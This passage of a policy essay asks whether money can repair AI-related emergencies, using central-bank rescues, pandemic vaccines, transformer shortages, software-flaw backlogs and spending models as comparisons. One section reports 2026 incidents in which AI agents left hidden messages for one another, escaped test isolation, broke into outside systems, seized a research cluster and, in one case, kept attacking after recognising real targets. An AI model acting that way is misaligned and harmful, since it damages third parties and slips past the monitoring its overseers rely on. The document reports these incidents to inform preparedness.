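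The Board judged that the extreme stress was over by 7 April. On the same day, the World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) recorded 5,020 deaths in the previous 24 hours and 72,614 in total. The total had been about 3,500 four weeks earlier, so confirmed deaths had doubled roughly every week while central banks were calming the markets. WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) estimates how many people the pandemic had killed, directly or indirectly, by the end of 2021. It includes deaths not confirmed as Covid-19, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. Even so, nearly all the deaths came after the financial panic had ended.

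In April 2020, hospitals were short of masks and other protective equipment, which central banks do not make. WHO had by then shipped about 900,000 surgical masks to 133 countries, an average of roughly 7,000 each.

### A head injury and a hurricane

The economist Brad DeLong's account of the 2008 crisis offers a way to separate the two parts of such an emergency. In *On the Faux-Puzzlement of Dan Davies*, he describes the crisis as a "head injury" to the system that coordinates the economy, rather than a hurricane that destroyed wealth. The factories and skills were still there, but people could not use them properly because nobody knew which financial firms would pay their debts. A lender of last resort can fix that problem by making payment certain again.

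DeLong is answering the writer Dan Davies, who thinks economists should find the aftermath of 2008 more puzzling than they do. Economies recovered within a couple of years from a pandemic that killed millions, but the financial crisis, which destroyed almost nothing physical, damaged them for more than a decade. Davies thinks the pandemic recovery was faster because in 2020 governments supplied large amounts of money and lenders gave borrowers more time, so fewer people had to default.

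This is good evidence that money can limit the economic damage from a physical disaster, but only the economy recovered. The pandemic also left most workers alive and most factories standing, so there was plenty to restart once people could go back to work. A disaster that killed more people or destroyed more equipment would leave less for money to restart.

### Four cases

The four conditions for a rescue with money can apply outside finance with a broader reading of the third. A central bank needs assets that keep their value. In a physical or informational emergency, the equivalent is whatever the rescue is meant to protect, such as people's health or the secrecy of a file.

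| | Agents outside their developer's control | Weights or dangerous knowledge spread | Disease outbreak | Damaged infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has AI caused it? | Yes, in 2026, with limited damage | Weights have leaked, without known catastrophe | No known case | No known case |
| Expectations drive the damage | No | No | No, infection does | Only the hoarding |
| The rescuer can create what people need | No, they need control of the agents | No, they need secrecy | No, they need treatment and protection | No, they need working equipment |
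| What the rescue protects stays intact | Mostly, so far | No | No, people die | Depends on what breaks |
| Help can arrive in time | Only if someone notices | Rarely | Only for later victims | Hours for a switch, years for some machines |

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. In May, during training, some of them began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service and then used flaws in that service to reach the internet. Their activity caused the service to fail in early July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been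 doing.

By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test. They obtained some private data there and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed that the grading also checked how they had found those answers. They continued for days without raising their scores.

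OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. They did this without breaking out of the test set-up, because an error had left an internet connection open. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, and they mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

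The three Claude models behaved differently when they saw evidence that their targets were real. The oldest continued its attack after recognising that they were real. The second considered the possibility but wrongly decided that it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped, although Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show that newer models are safer.

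More disclosures came on 5 August. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent had faked identities to plant malicious software and another had broken into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that a British evaluation found that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online.

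A loan would not have ended any of these incidents sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic had money, but they did not know anything was wrong. Sixty-eight days passed between the first message on OpenAI's board and the alert that exposed the agents, although one internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May. Anthropic found all three of its incidents on 24 July, though the earliest dates from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed either. Both companies began stopping tests the day they learned of the incidents. OpenAI says a monitoring system it already used elsewhere would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

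Most of the damage was repairable. Engineers can replace passwords and rebuild systems, but they cannot recall private data that someone has already copied from a public page. OpenAI also isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible. A much worse incident, in which agents copy themselves onto computers that nobody can find or switch off, remains a forecast. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself elsewhere in any of the three incidents. OpenAI calls its own incident a "warning shot" and thinks today's models could cause a real loss of control.

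### Weights and knowledge that spread

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the ones people had already downloaded. The leak did little known harm, and Meta later published newer models openly. Many developers now do the same, so the spread of weights is not an emergency in itself. The forecast emergency is that someone will steal or publish a model that gives many people a dangerous new ability.

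That could happen without a theft. OpenAI expects that other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, will soon match the abilities of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Once people have downloaded a model and can run it on their own computers, its developer can no longer withdraw it.

Money is of little use after model weights leak, because copying them costs almost nothing. Unlike someone who buys back a stolen painting, a developer who pays the thief has only a promise that the thief hasn't kept a copy. No one can create more secrecy the way a central bank creates more money. In the earlier example of a failing developer, paying 1 a quarter to guard its weights could therefore prevent a great deal of harm, while paying 100 after they had spread might prevent none.

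A leaked software flaw becomes less dangerous as people install the fix. But knowledge that helps someone make a weapon stays dangerous until there is a good defence against the weapon, which may take many years or never come.

### An outbreak that AI helped to cause

Nobody has publicly traced a disease outbreak to AI. The forecast rests partly on how well models answer questions that used to need a specialist. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists, even on questions in their own fields. A month later Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. Causing an epidemic is much harder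 than answering questions, because it also requires materials, equipment and manual skill, but models have improved considerably since May 2025.

Fear makes a bank run worse because each frightened depositor who withdraws money makes the bank more likely to fail. In an epidemic, fear can help, because people who stay at home lower everyone else's risk of infection. Restoring confidence could therefore do harm if people went out again before it was safe.

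Delay also does more harm. If infections double every week, a response that starts four weeks late faces sixteen times as many. A government can pay for vaccines and treatments, but they take time to develop and make. People die in the meantime, and ending the outbreak doesn't reverse those deaths.

### Damage to physical infrastructure

No AI agent is publicly known to have destroyed part of a power grid or a water system, but hackers have attacked such systems. An attack in December 2015 cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power came back within hours because the equipment still worked and staff could operate the switches by hand.

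If an attack wrecked large transformers, a utility with unlimited credit could order replacements at once and still wait two years or more, unless somebody had kept spares. Few factories make these transformers, and they usually build each one to order. This is the most reversible of the four cases because money would eventually restore the grid, though it could not bring back patients who died because a hospital lost power.

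AI agents may soon be able to operate more physical equipment. Anthropic has begun previewing a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, starting with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. The specification is meant to make this work safe, but it also shows that developers expect agents to do more of it.

### Deciding when a mistake is permanent

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. A government that waits can still build later, but one that builds now cannot bring the wilderness back. If the government expects to learn more about the costs and benefits, waiting has additional value because it leaves the government free to act on what it learns. Arrow and Fisher showed that building now can therefore be a mistake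 even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. There is a 90 per cent chance that the model is safe, in which case publishing it will bring a gain of 10, and a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing it will cause a loss of 60. If the developer waits until it knows which is true, the gain falls to 8, but the developer can avoid the loss by not publishing a dangerous model. The last row of the table shows what would happen if publication could be undone for 5.

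| Choice | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no way back | 10 | −60 | 3 |
| Wait and learn | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Publish now, and undo it if necessary | 10 | −5 | 8.5 |

Publishing now is worth 3, which is better than never publishing, but waiting is worth 7.2. If the developer could undo publication, publishing now would be better than waiting. With these gains and losses, waiting is better than irreversible publication when the chance of danger is above about 3 per cent, but better than reversible publication only when that chance is above about 29 per cent.

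Running the model on the developer's own servers comes close to the last row, because the developer can switch the model off. That doesn't reverse everything, since users may already have done harm or learned something dangerous.

Emergency lenders can act quickly because they can correct an overreaction later. DeLong quotes Donald Kohn, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, whose advice for a financial crisis was "Just go fast. Go hard. Go soon." Kohn would deal with the moral hazard afterwards, through regulation. A central bank that buys too many government bonds can sell them again, as the Bank of England did after its purchases in 2022. A developer that publishes dangerous model weights has no comparable way to undo the release.

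But waiting helps only if the developer learns something from it. If the developer's tests would catch a dangerous model only 30 per cent of the time, waiting and then publishing any model that passed would be worth 3, the same as publishing now. The benefit of waiting also shrinks if a rival might publish an equally dangerous model in the meantime. If the rival's model would cause the same loss, waiting is no better than publishing now once the chance of its release reaches 70 per cent. Developers therefore have a reason to agree on a delay, since each gains less from waiting alone.

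Another difficulty is that the 2026 incidents happened during training and testing, when the developers were supposed to be learning whether the models were safe. In the example, a 7 per cent chance that the tests would cause a loss of 60 would cancel the advantage of waiting.

Delay can do permanent harm too. If the model would speed up the search for a medicine, some patients may die while the developer waits. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile if it cuts the gain from 10 to about 3.3. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports the choice that keeps more options open, but that choice may be hard to identify when lives depend on the benefits.

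### Paying for harm and undoing it

A court can order a company to pay for the harm it causes, but the company can pay only what it has. The legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm worth 50 that causes harm of 500 can pay a tenth of it. Its owners lose 50 whether the harm is 50, 500 or 5,000, so they have too little reason to prevent the larger harms.

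Suppose the chance of the accident is 1 per cent, and a precaution costing 2 would prevent it. The precaution saves society 5 on average, so it is well worth buying. But it saves the firm only 0.5, because the firm can never lose more than 50. The firm also has little reason to insure against the full harm, because a fair premium would be 5 and would mostly protect other people.

A government can require the firm to buy insurance anyway. An insurer that had to pay the full 500 would want the firm to take the precaution, and could charge the firm less for doing so. This works only if the insurer can check that the firm has done so, which may be difficult with risks this new. Companies can also share the cost of a disaster. American nuclear operators must carry private insurance, and all must contribute if an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's cover.

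The largest AI developers are worth far more than the firm in the example, but victims could not count on receiving that value, because it depends mostly on future income. If a developer's model caused a disaster, customers might leave and regulators might shut the company down, so its value would fall just as the claims arrived. An insurer could also fail if one event produced claims everywhere at once.

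A state can pay more than any company or insurer, and could give the victims the full 500. But the payment would not replace anything the accident destroyed. It would move part of the loss from the victims to taxpayers or, if prices rose, to everyone who holds money. That is usually fairer than leaving the victims to bear it alone.

Compensation can restore some losses more fully than others. A family can use it to rebuild a house and regain something close to what it had. A payment after a death can replace a parent's wages and pay for a child's education, but it cannot bring the parent back. If a thief copies a dangerous model, a court can award damages to the developer, but the money doesn't make the model secret again. The people whom the thief may later harm cannot claim compensation yet, because nobody knows who they are.

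The prospect of having to pay can still prevent harm by making companies more careful. Shavell's argument implies that this incentive is weakest where the harm is largest relative to the company's assets.

### Hoarding and panic after a physical shock

Central banks can still help in a physical emergency, because such emergencies usually cause financial panics too. The Financial Stability Board thinks it highly likely that, without central banks, the stress of March 2020 would have become much worse and companies would have struggled to raise money. Those companies would presumably have included some makers of masks, tests and medicines. A financial panic can therefore worsen a physical disaster, and stopping the panic can save jobs and perhaps lives.

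Companies hoarded cash in March 2020 because they did not know when they could next borrow. In the two weeks to 25 March, European and American firms drew at least $124 billion from their credit lines, according to Financial Times figures cited by the Board. Central banks could deal with this because they create the cash that companies were hoarding.

Hoarding of goods is harder to stop with money than a bank run. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut a pipeline that carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Drivers filled their tanks because they expected others to do the same, and thousands of petrol stations ran out. This was like a bank run, but people wanted petrol, which the Fed cannot create. The shortage eased after the company restarted the pipeline. Colonial had paid the attackers about $4.4 million for a tool to unlock its files, but the tool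 was so slow that the company also relied on its own backups.

An AI emergency could produce both kinds of hoarding. The Bank of England says recent failures to control AI agents are among the developments making cyber attacks and operational failures a more prominent threat to financial stability. If an agent damaged a power grid, households might hoard fuel and batteries while investors sold the shares and bonds of every AI company, even those with no connection to the agent. A central bank could slow the forced selling by lending against sound assets, as in the panics described earlier, but it could not stop households from hoarding fuel and batteries.

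The Financial Stability Board warns that central banks took on financial risk to stop the financial panic in 2020, and that investors who expect another rescue may prepare less carefully for the next shock. The central banks' risk was smallest on government bonds, which the US Treasury would repay however long the pandemic lasted, and larger on loans to businesses that the virus kept closed.

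## Can public spending buy the missing help in time?

Central banks mostly lend, but governments can also spend money on doctors, engineers and machines. If a shortage of these turns an AI emergency into a disaster, a rich government might seem able to prevent the disaster by paying for more.

The obstacle to buying help in time is supply. The Federal Reserve created $22.6 billion for the Bank of New York in one night in 1985, and could have created ten times as much just as quickly, but nobody can train a thousand nurses overnight. Trained people, equipment, stocks and working systems make up a country's real capacity, which takes time to build no matter how much anyone pays.

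### Ten towns and six transformers

Suppose ten towns have each lost a transformer, and the only factory that makes them can build six this year. One town would pay 10 for a replacement, the next would pay 9, and so on down to 1. The six highest bidders buy at a price just above 4, which is enough to outbid the seventh. If a government gives every town another 5 to bid with, the same six towns get the same six transformers, but the price rises to just above 9 and the factory's owners collect an extra 30 in total.

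Giving the money to one town has more effect. Perhaps the town that could offer only 2 has the region's main hospital. With another 5 it can offer 7 and get a transformer, but the town that would have paid 5 now goes without. This may be a good use of public money, since a town's budget is a poor measure of its need. Four towns are still without power, and helping one of them without hurting another would require producing a seventh transformer.

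High prices encourage manufacturers to add shifts and build factories, so emergency spending achieves more when supply can grow quickly. The speed of that growth is very different for vaccines, electrical transformers and software repairs.

### Covid vaccines in eleven months

Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on about 11 January 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December.

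Government money made Covid-19 vaccines available sooner. A company normally waits for trial results before it starts mass production, because many vaccines fail. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine was authorised, and it gave Moderna nearly $1 billion to develop another. With buyers committed, companies made doses while the trials were running, and Pfizer's first shipments left its factory two days after the authorisation.

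Money had less effect on the trials. Moderna settled its vaccine's design within days of seeing the genome and gave it to the first volunteer on 16 March. The final trials of both vaccines began on 27 July. The companies then had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus in ordinary life, and the FDA wanted at least half of all volunteers observed for two months after their last dose. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, so meeting that requirement alone took about twelve weeks. With more money, the companies could have recruited volunteers faster, but they could not have shortened the two months. Regulators could have accepted less evidence, but that would have been a decision about risk rather than money.

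Earlier spending did save time. Moderna could design its vaccine in days because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses, largely at public expense. Earlier spending would also have helped states vaccinate people faster. By 30 December the US had distributed 12.4 million doses, but only 2.8 million people had received one. State health officials had asked for $8.4 billion to run the vaccination campaign and had received about $340 million before Congress approved more on 21 December. With more money earlier, they could have hired staff and set up booking systems while the trials were running.

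*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, credits vaccines and high uptake with finally bringing the Covid fatality rate down sharply. It also describes how governments put their own countries first in obtaining vaccines. Advance orders increased the total supply, but they also determined who got the early doses, as the grant to the hospital's town did.

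In 2021 the G7 backed a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The plan depends on prototype vaccines, trial networks and spare factory space, which somebody must pay for between pandemics.

### Transformers in two to four years

Large power transformers change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances. The wait for one rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to an average of 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Wood Mackenzie's survey from the second quarter of 2025, cited by Power Magazine, found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that raise the voltage at power stations. In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

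Buyers of power transformers have already tried paying more. Prices have risen 77 per cent since 2019, according to Power Magazine. Part of the increase went to the manufacturers as profit, much as the factory in the example collected the extra 30. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that manufacturers' margins on these units had grown fourfold.

Data centres are a large part of the demand. Tuddenham (2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*) reports that a Johns Hopkins University study published in November 2026 forecasts acute American shortages by 2030, and that data centres could cause up to two-thirds of the gap. Yury Dvorkin, who led the study, told Trapnell (2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*) that electricity companies have to outbid well-funded data-centre developers who will pay extra for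 speed. After an attack on the grid, a government buying replacements would also be bidding against the AI industry.

New transformer factories take years to build. Hitachi Energy is spending $528 million on a plant in Mississippi that will start production in 2029 (Kowalski 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*). It will make transformers of up to 230 kilovolts, but the main American transmission lines run at 345 kilovolts or more. A company that started such a plant in 2021 might have been producing by 2024. But a company that builds for a rush of orders may be left with an idle factory when the rush ends, so it might need a government to promise to buy its transformers, as governments did with vaccines.

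A spare that already exists saves far more time. In a 2012 test, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved specially designed spare transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them running within a week. Suppose keeping a spare for a year costs as much as customers lose in one week without a transformer. With a 128-week wait for a new transformer, a spare that can be running in a week is worth keeping if the chance of needing it in a given year is above 0.8 per cent. When the wait was 50 weeks, the chance had to be above 2 per cent.

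Electricity companies can spend less on spare transformers by sharing them. If ten companies each have a 5 per cent chance of losing one transformer in a year, and the losses are independent, two shared spares are enough in almost 99 years out of 100. Two would not be enough if one attacker hit eight companies on the same night, just as a bank's cash is enough only while its depositors withdraw for unrelated reasons. The companies also need compatible transformers, because a spare built for one voltage may be useless at another.

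American electricity companies already have an agreement that obliges members to sell spare equipment to one another after a terrorist attack, but only if the president has declared an emergency. Damage by an AI agent that no terrorist had directed might not qualify.

### Software flaws that wait for people

Software should be quicker to repair, because copying a finished fix costs almost nothing. But somebody has to check each reported flaw and write the fix, and AI models now find flaws much faster than people can do either. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used Claude Mythos Preview and other models to search important software for flaws. By 2 November, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source programs, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

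Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of these findings. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the programs' maintainers and had yet to report 193 (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). The rest were duplicates or findings Anthropic had withdrawn.

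Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws, counting any fix released after the report, even if the maintainer never replied. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are those of the 629 that the ledger also marks as fixed. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. The share fixed is about 4 per cent using the 217 and 12 per cent using the 629.

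The two counts also differ on recent progress. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard in September, and the dashboard figure rose by 208 over about the same period. The ledger probably lags behind the repairs.

Even Anthropic's figures imply a long queue. Openwall (2026) recorded that on 22 May the dashboard showed 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws. Maintainers have since fixed about 23 a week. At that rate, fixing the other 4,458 reported flaws would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported no more, though some will turn out not to be real.

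Checking the findings causes the first delay. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, about one in six, and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The company now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which moves the work to people who may already be overloaded. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Poireault reports that of the 34 assessed so far, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Maintainers also cannot rely on the model's severity ratings to decide which flaws to fix first. Among flaws that both had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only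 51.3 per cent.

Companies that repair their own products have been much faster. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Engineers at these companies know the code and can release a fix without persuading a volunteer to accept it.

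This is the best of the three cases for public spending. Paying maintainers and reviewers from a year earlier could probably have prevented much of the backlog. Spending now would still help within months, because many programmers already have most of the skills, though they would need time to learn each project. AI may also take over more of the checking, and new copies of a model don't need years of training.

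| | Main causes of delay | What money can do once the emergency starts | What earlier money can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid vaccine | Trials, then too few people giving injections | Start production before the trials end | Prepare prototypes, trial sites and vaccination staff |
| Large transformer | Too few factories | Move a buyer up the queue | Replace a wait of years with about a week, if a spare fits |
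| Software flaws | Too few people to check and fix them | Hire programmers, who need time to learn the code | Have paid maintainers and reviewers already at work |

### Plans for an AI emergency

Most proposals for AI emergencies are meant to save time on decisions rather than supplies. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft international agreements now and keep them ready to sign. They cite an amendment on refrigerant gases that the United States and others drafted years before countries adopted it in 2016.

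They also want each government to have emergency powers that take effect automatically when events meet conditions set in advance. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict an AI system and alert other countries, all under court supervision. Government AI safety institutes, which now mainly test models and do research, would get a formal role in a crisis and form response teams with allied countries. Developers would build in ways to shut their systems down, and officials would rehearse their emergency response.

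An automatic trigger is harder to design for AI than for emergency lending. A central bank can watch a bond's price all day, but OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for 68 days before an alert exposed them. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the authorities cannot see into the private equipment that most AI systems run on, and suggest that outsiders watch the systems' public behaviour for unusual patterns until a better method is possible.

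China has gone further in writing AI into its national emergency plans. Its February 2025 plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In September 2025, a national standards committee issued a response guide for companies that offer generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten types and four severity levels, and describes what to do before, during and after each one. China can also use the disaster-response system it has built since the early 2000s, which already assigns responsibilities and moves resources.

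Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and that its preparations for catastrophe are underdeveloped. They propose requiring developers to say in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger which safeguards. They compare this requirement to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

Several governments have also set deadlines for reporting incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A prompt report lets responders start sooner, but somebody still has to train and equip them.

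| Measure | Already exists | Only proposed, or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers and authority | China's national plan and severity levels; reporting deadlines in California | Emergency powers that start automatically; agreements ready to sign |
| Response teams | National cybersecurity teams; WHO outbreak teams | A cross-border team for AI |
| Exercises | Simulations by Chatham House and others | Routine rehearsals by the people who would have to decide |
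| Ways to intervene | Developers can switch off models on their own servers | Agreed shutdown procedures; chips that report where and how they are used |
| Stocks and backups | Shared transformers; protected copies of bank records | Vaccines within 100 days |

The stocks in the last row come from older planning for attacks, bank failures and pandemics. They would be useful whether or not AI caused the damage, so a government can justify paying for them without first settling how dangerous AI is. The measures specific to AI are mostly cheaper, but many need agreement between competing countries or companies.

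### How much to spend beforehand

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) estimates how much a country should spend to lower the risk that AI kills everyone. That outcome is far worse than a damaged grid, and the money would go to prevention rather than response. Jones starts with the figure US agencies use for the value of preventing one death, about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the US produces per person in a year.

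In Jones's model, the danger comes once, at the end of a decade. If a country has spent a total of X years' worth of its gross domestic product (GDP) by then, the remaining risk is

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^X],

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share removed by spending one full year's GDP. Jones's main case sets δ₀ at 1 per cent and both φ and ξ at a half. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

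| Change from the main case | Best spending, per cent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5 per cent | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of assumptions, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year, but in a third of the runs it was zero. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. In the main case, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of expected benefit. If spending were one-fifth as effective, that dollar would buy only 60 cents' worth.

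Most of these results count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without relying on the value of future generations.

Jones compares the results with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the New York Fed, doubts the comparison because Covid deaths and the cost of preventing them were fairly clear, whereas it is much less clear how AI would cause a catastrophe or what the money would buy. Lashkari also suspects bias in surveys that ask AI researchers about the risk. Such bias would have a limited effect on Jones's results, because the main case assumes a risk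 of only 1 per cent, while the median answer in the survey Jones cites was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

The objection about what the money would buy is more serious, since ξ is an assumption that nobody has measured. Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast companies develop AI, so a country cannot choose its safety spending separately from the pace of AI development. If nobody knows the probabilities, averaging over them as Jones does may also be wrong. A cautious government might instead plan for the worst plausible risk, which could mean spending more.

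The model also has no limit on real capacity. Lashkari puts all American investment in AI at about 1 per cent of GDP at the time, so spending 8 per cent on safety alone would require many times more researchers and engineers than the field has. Much of the money would initially go to higher salaries, just as the towns' grants went to the transformer factory. If each dollar were half as effective at reducing the risk as Jones assumes, optimal spending under his equation would still be about 13 per cent of GDP a year, but it would remove only 37 per cent of the removable risk instead of 67 per cent. Below about a quarter of the assumed effectiveness, optimal spending would be zero.

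The model treats the decade as a single period, so a dollar spent in the last year counts as much as one spent in the first. But if researchers take five years to train, those who start in the ninth year won't be ready for a danger at the end of the tenth. A government that accepted Jones's estimate would therefore do better to begin with a smaller sum for training people and building test facilities, and spend more as those people and facilities became available.
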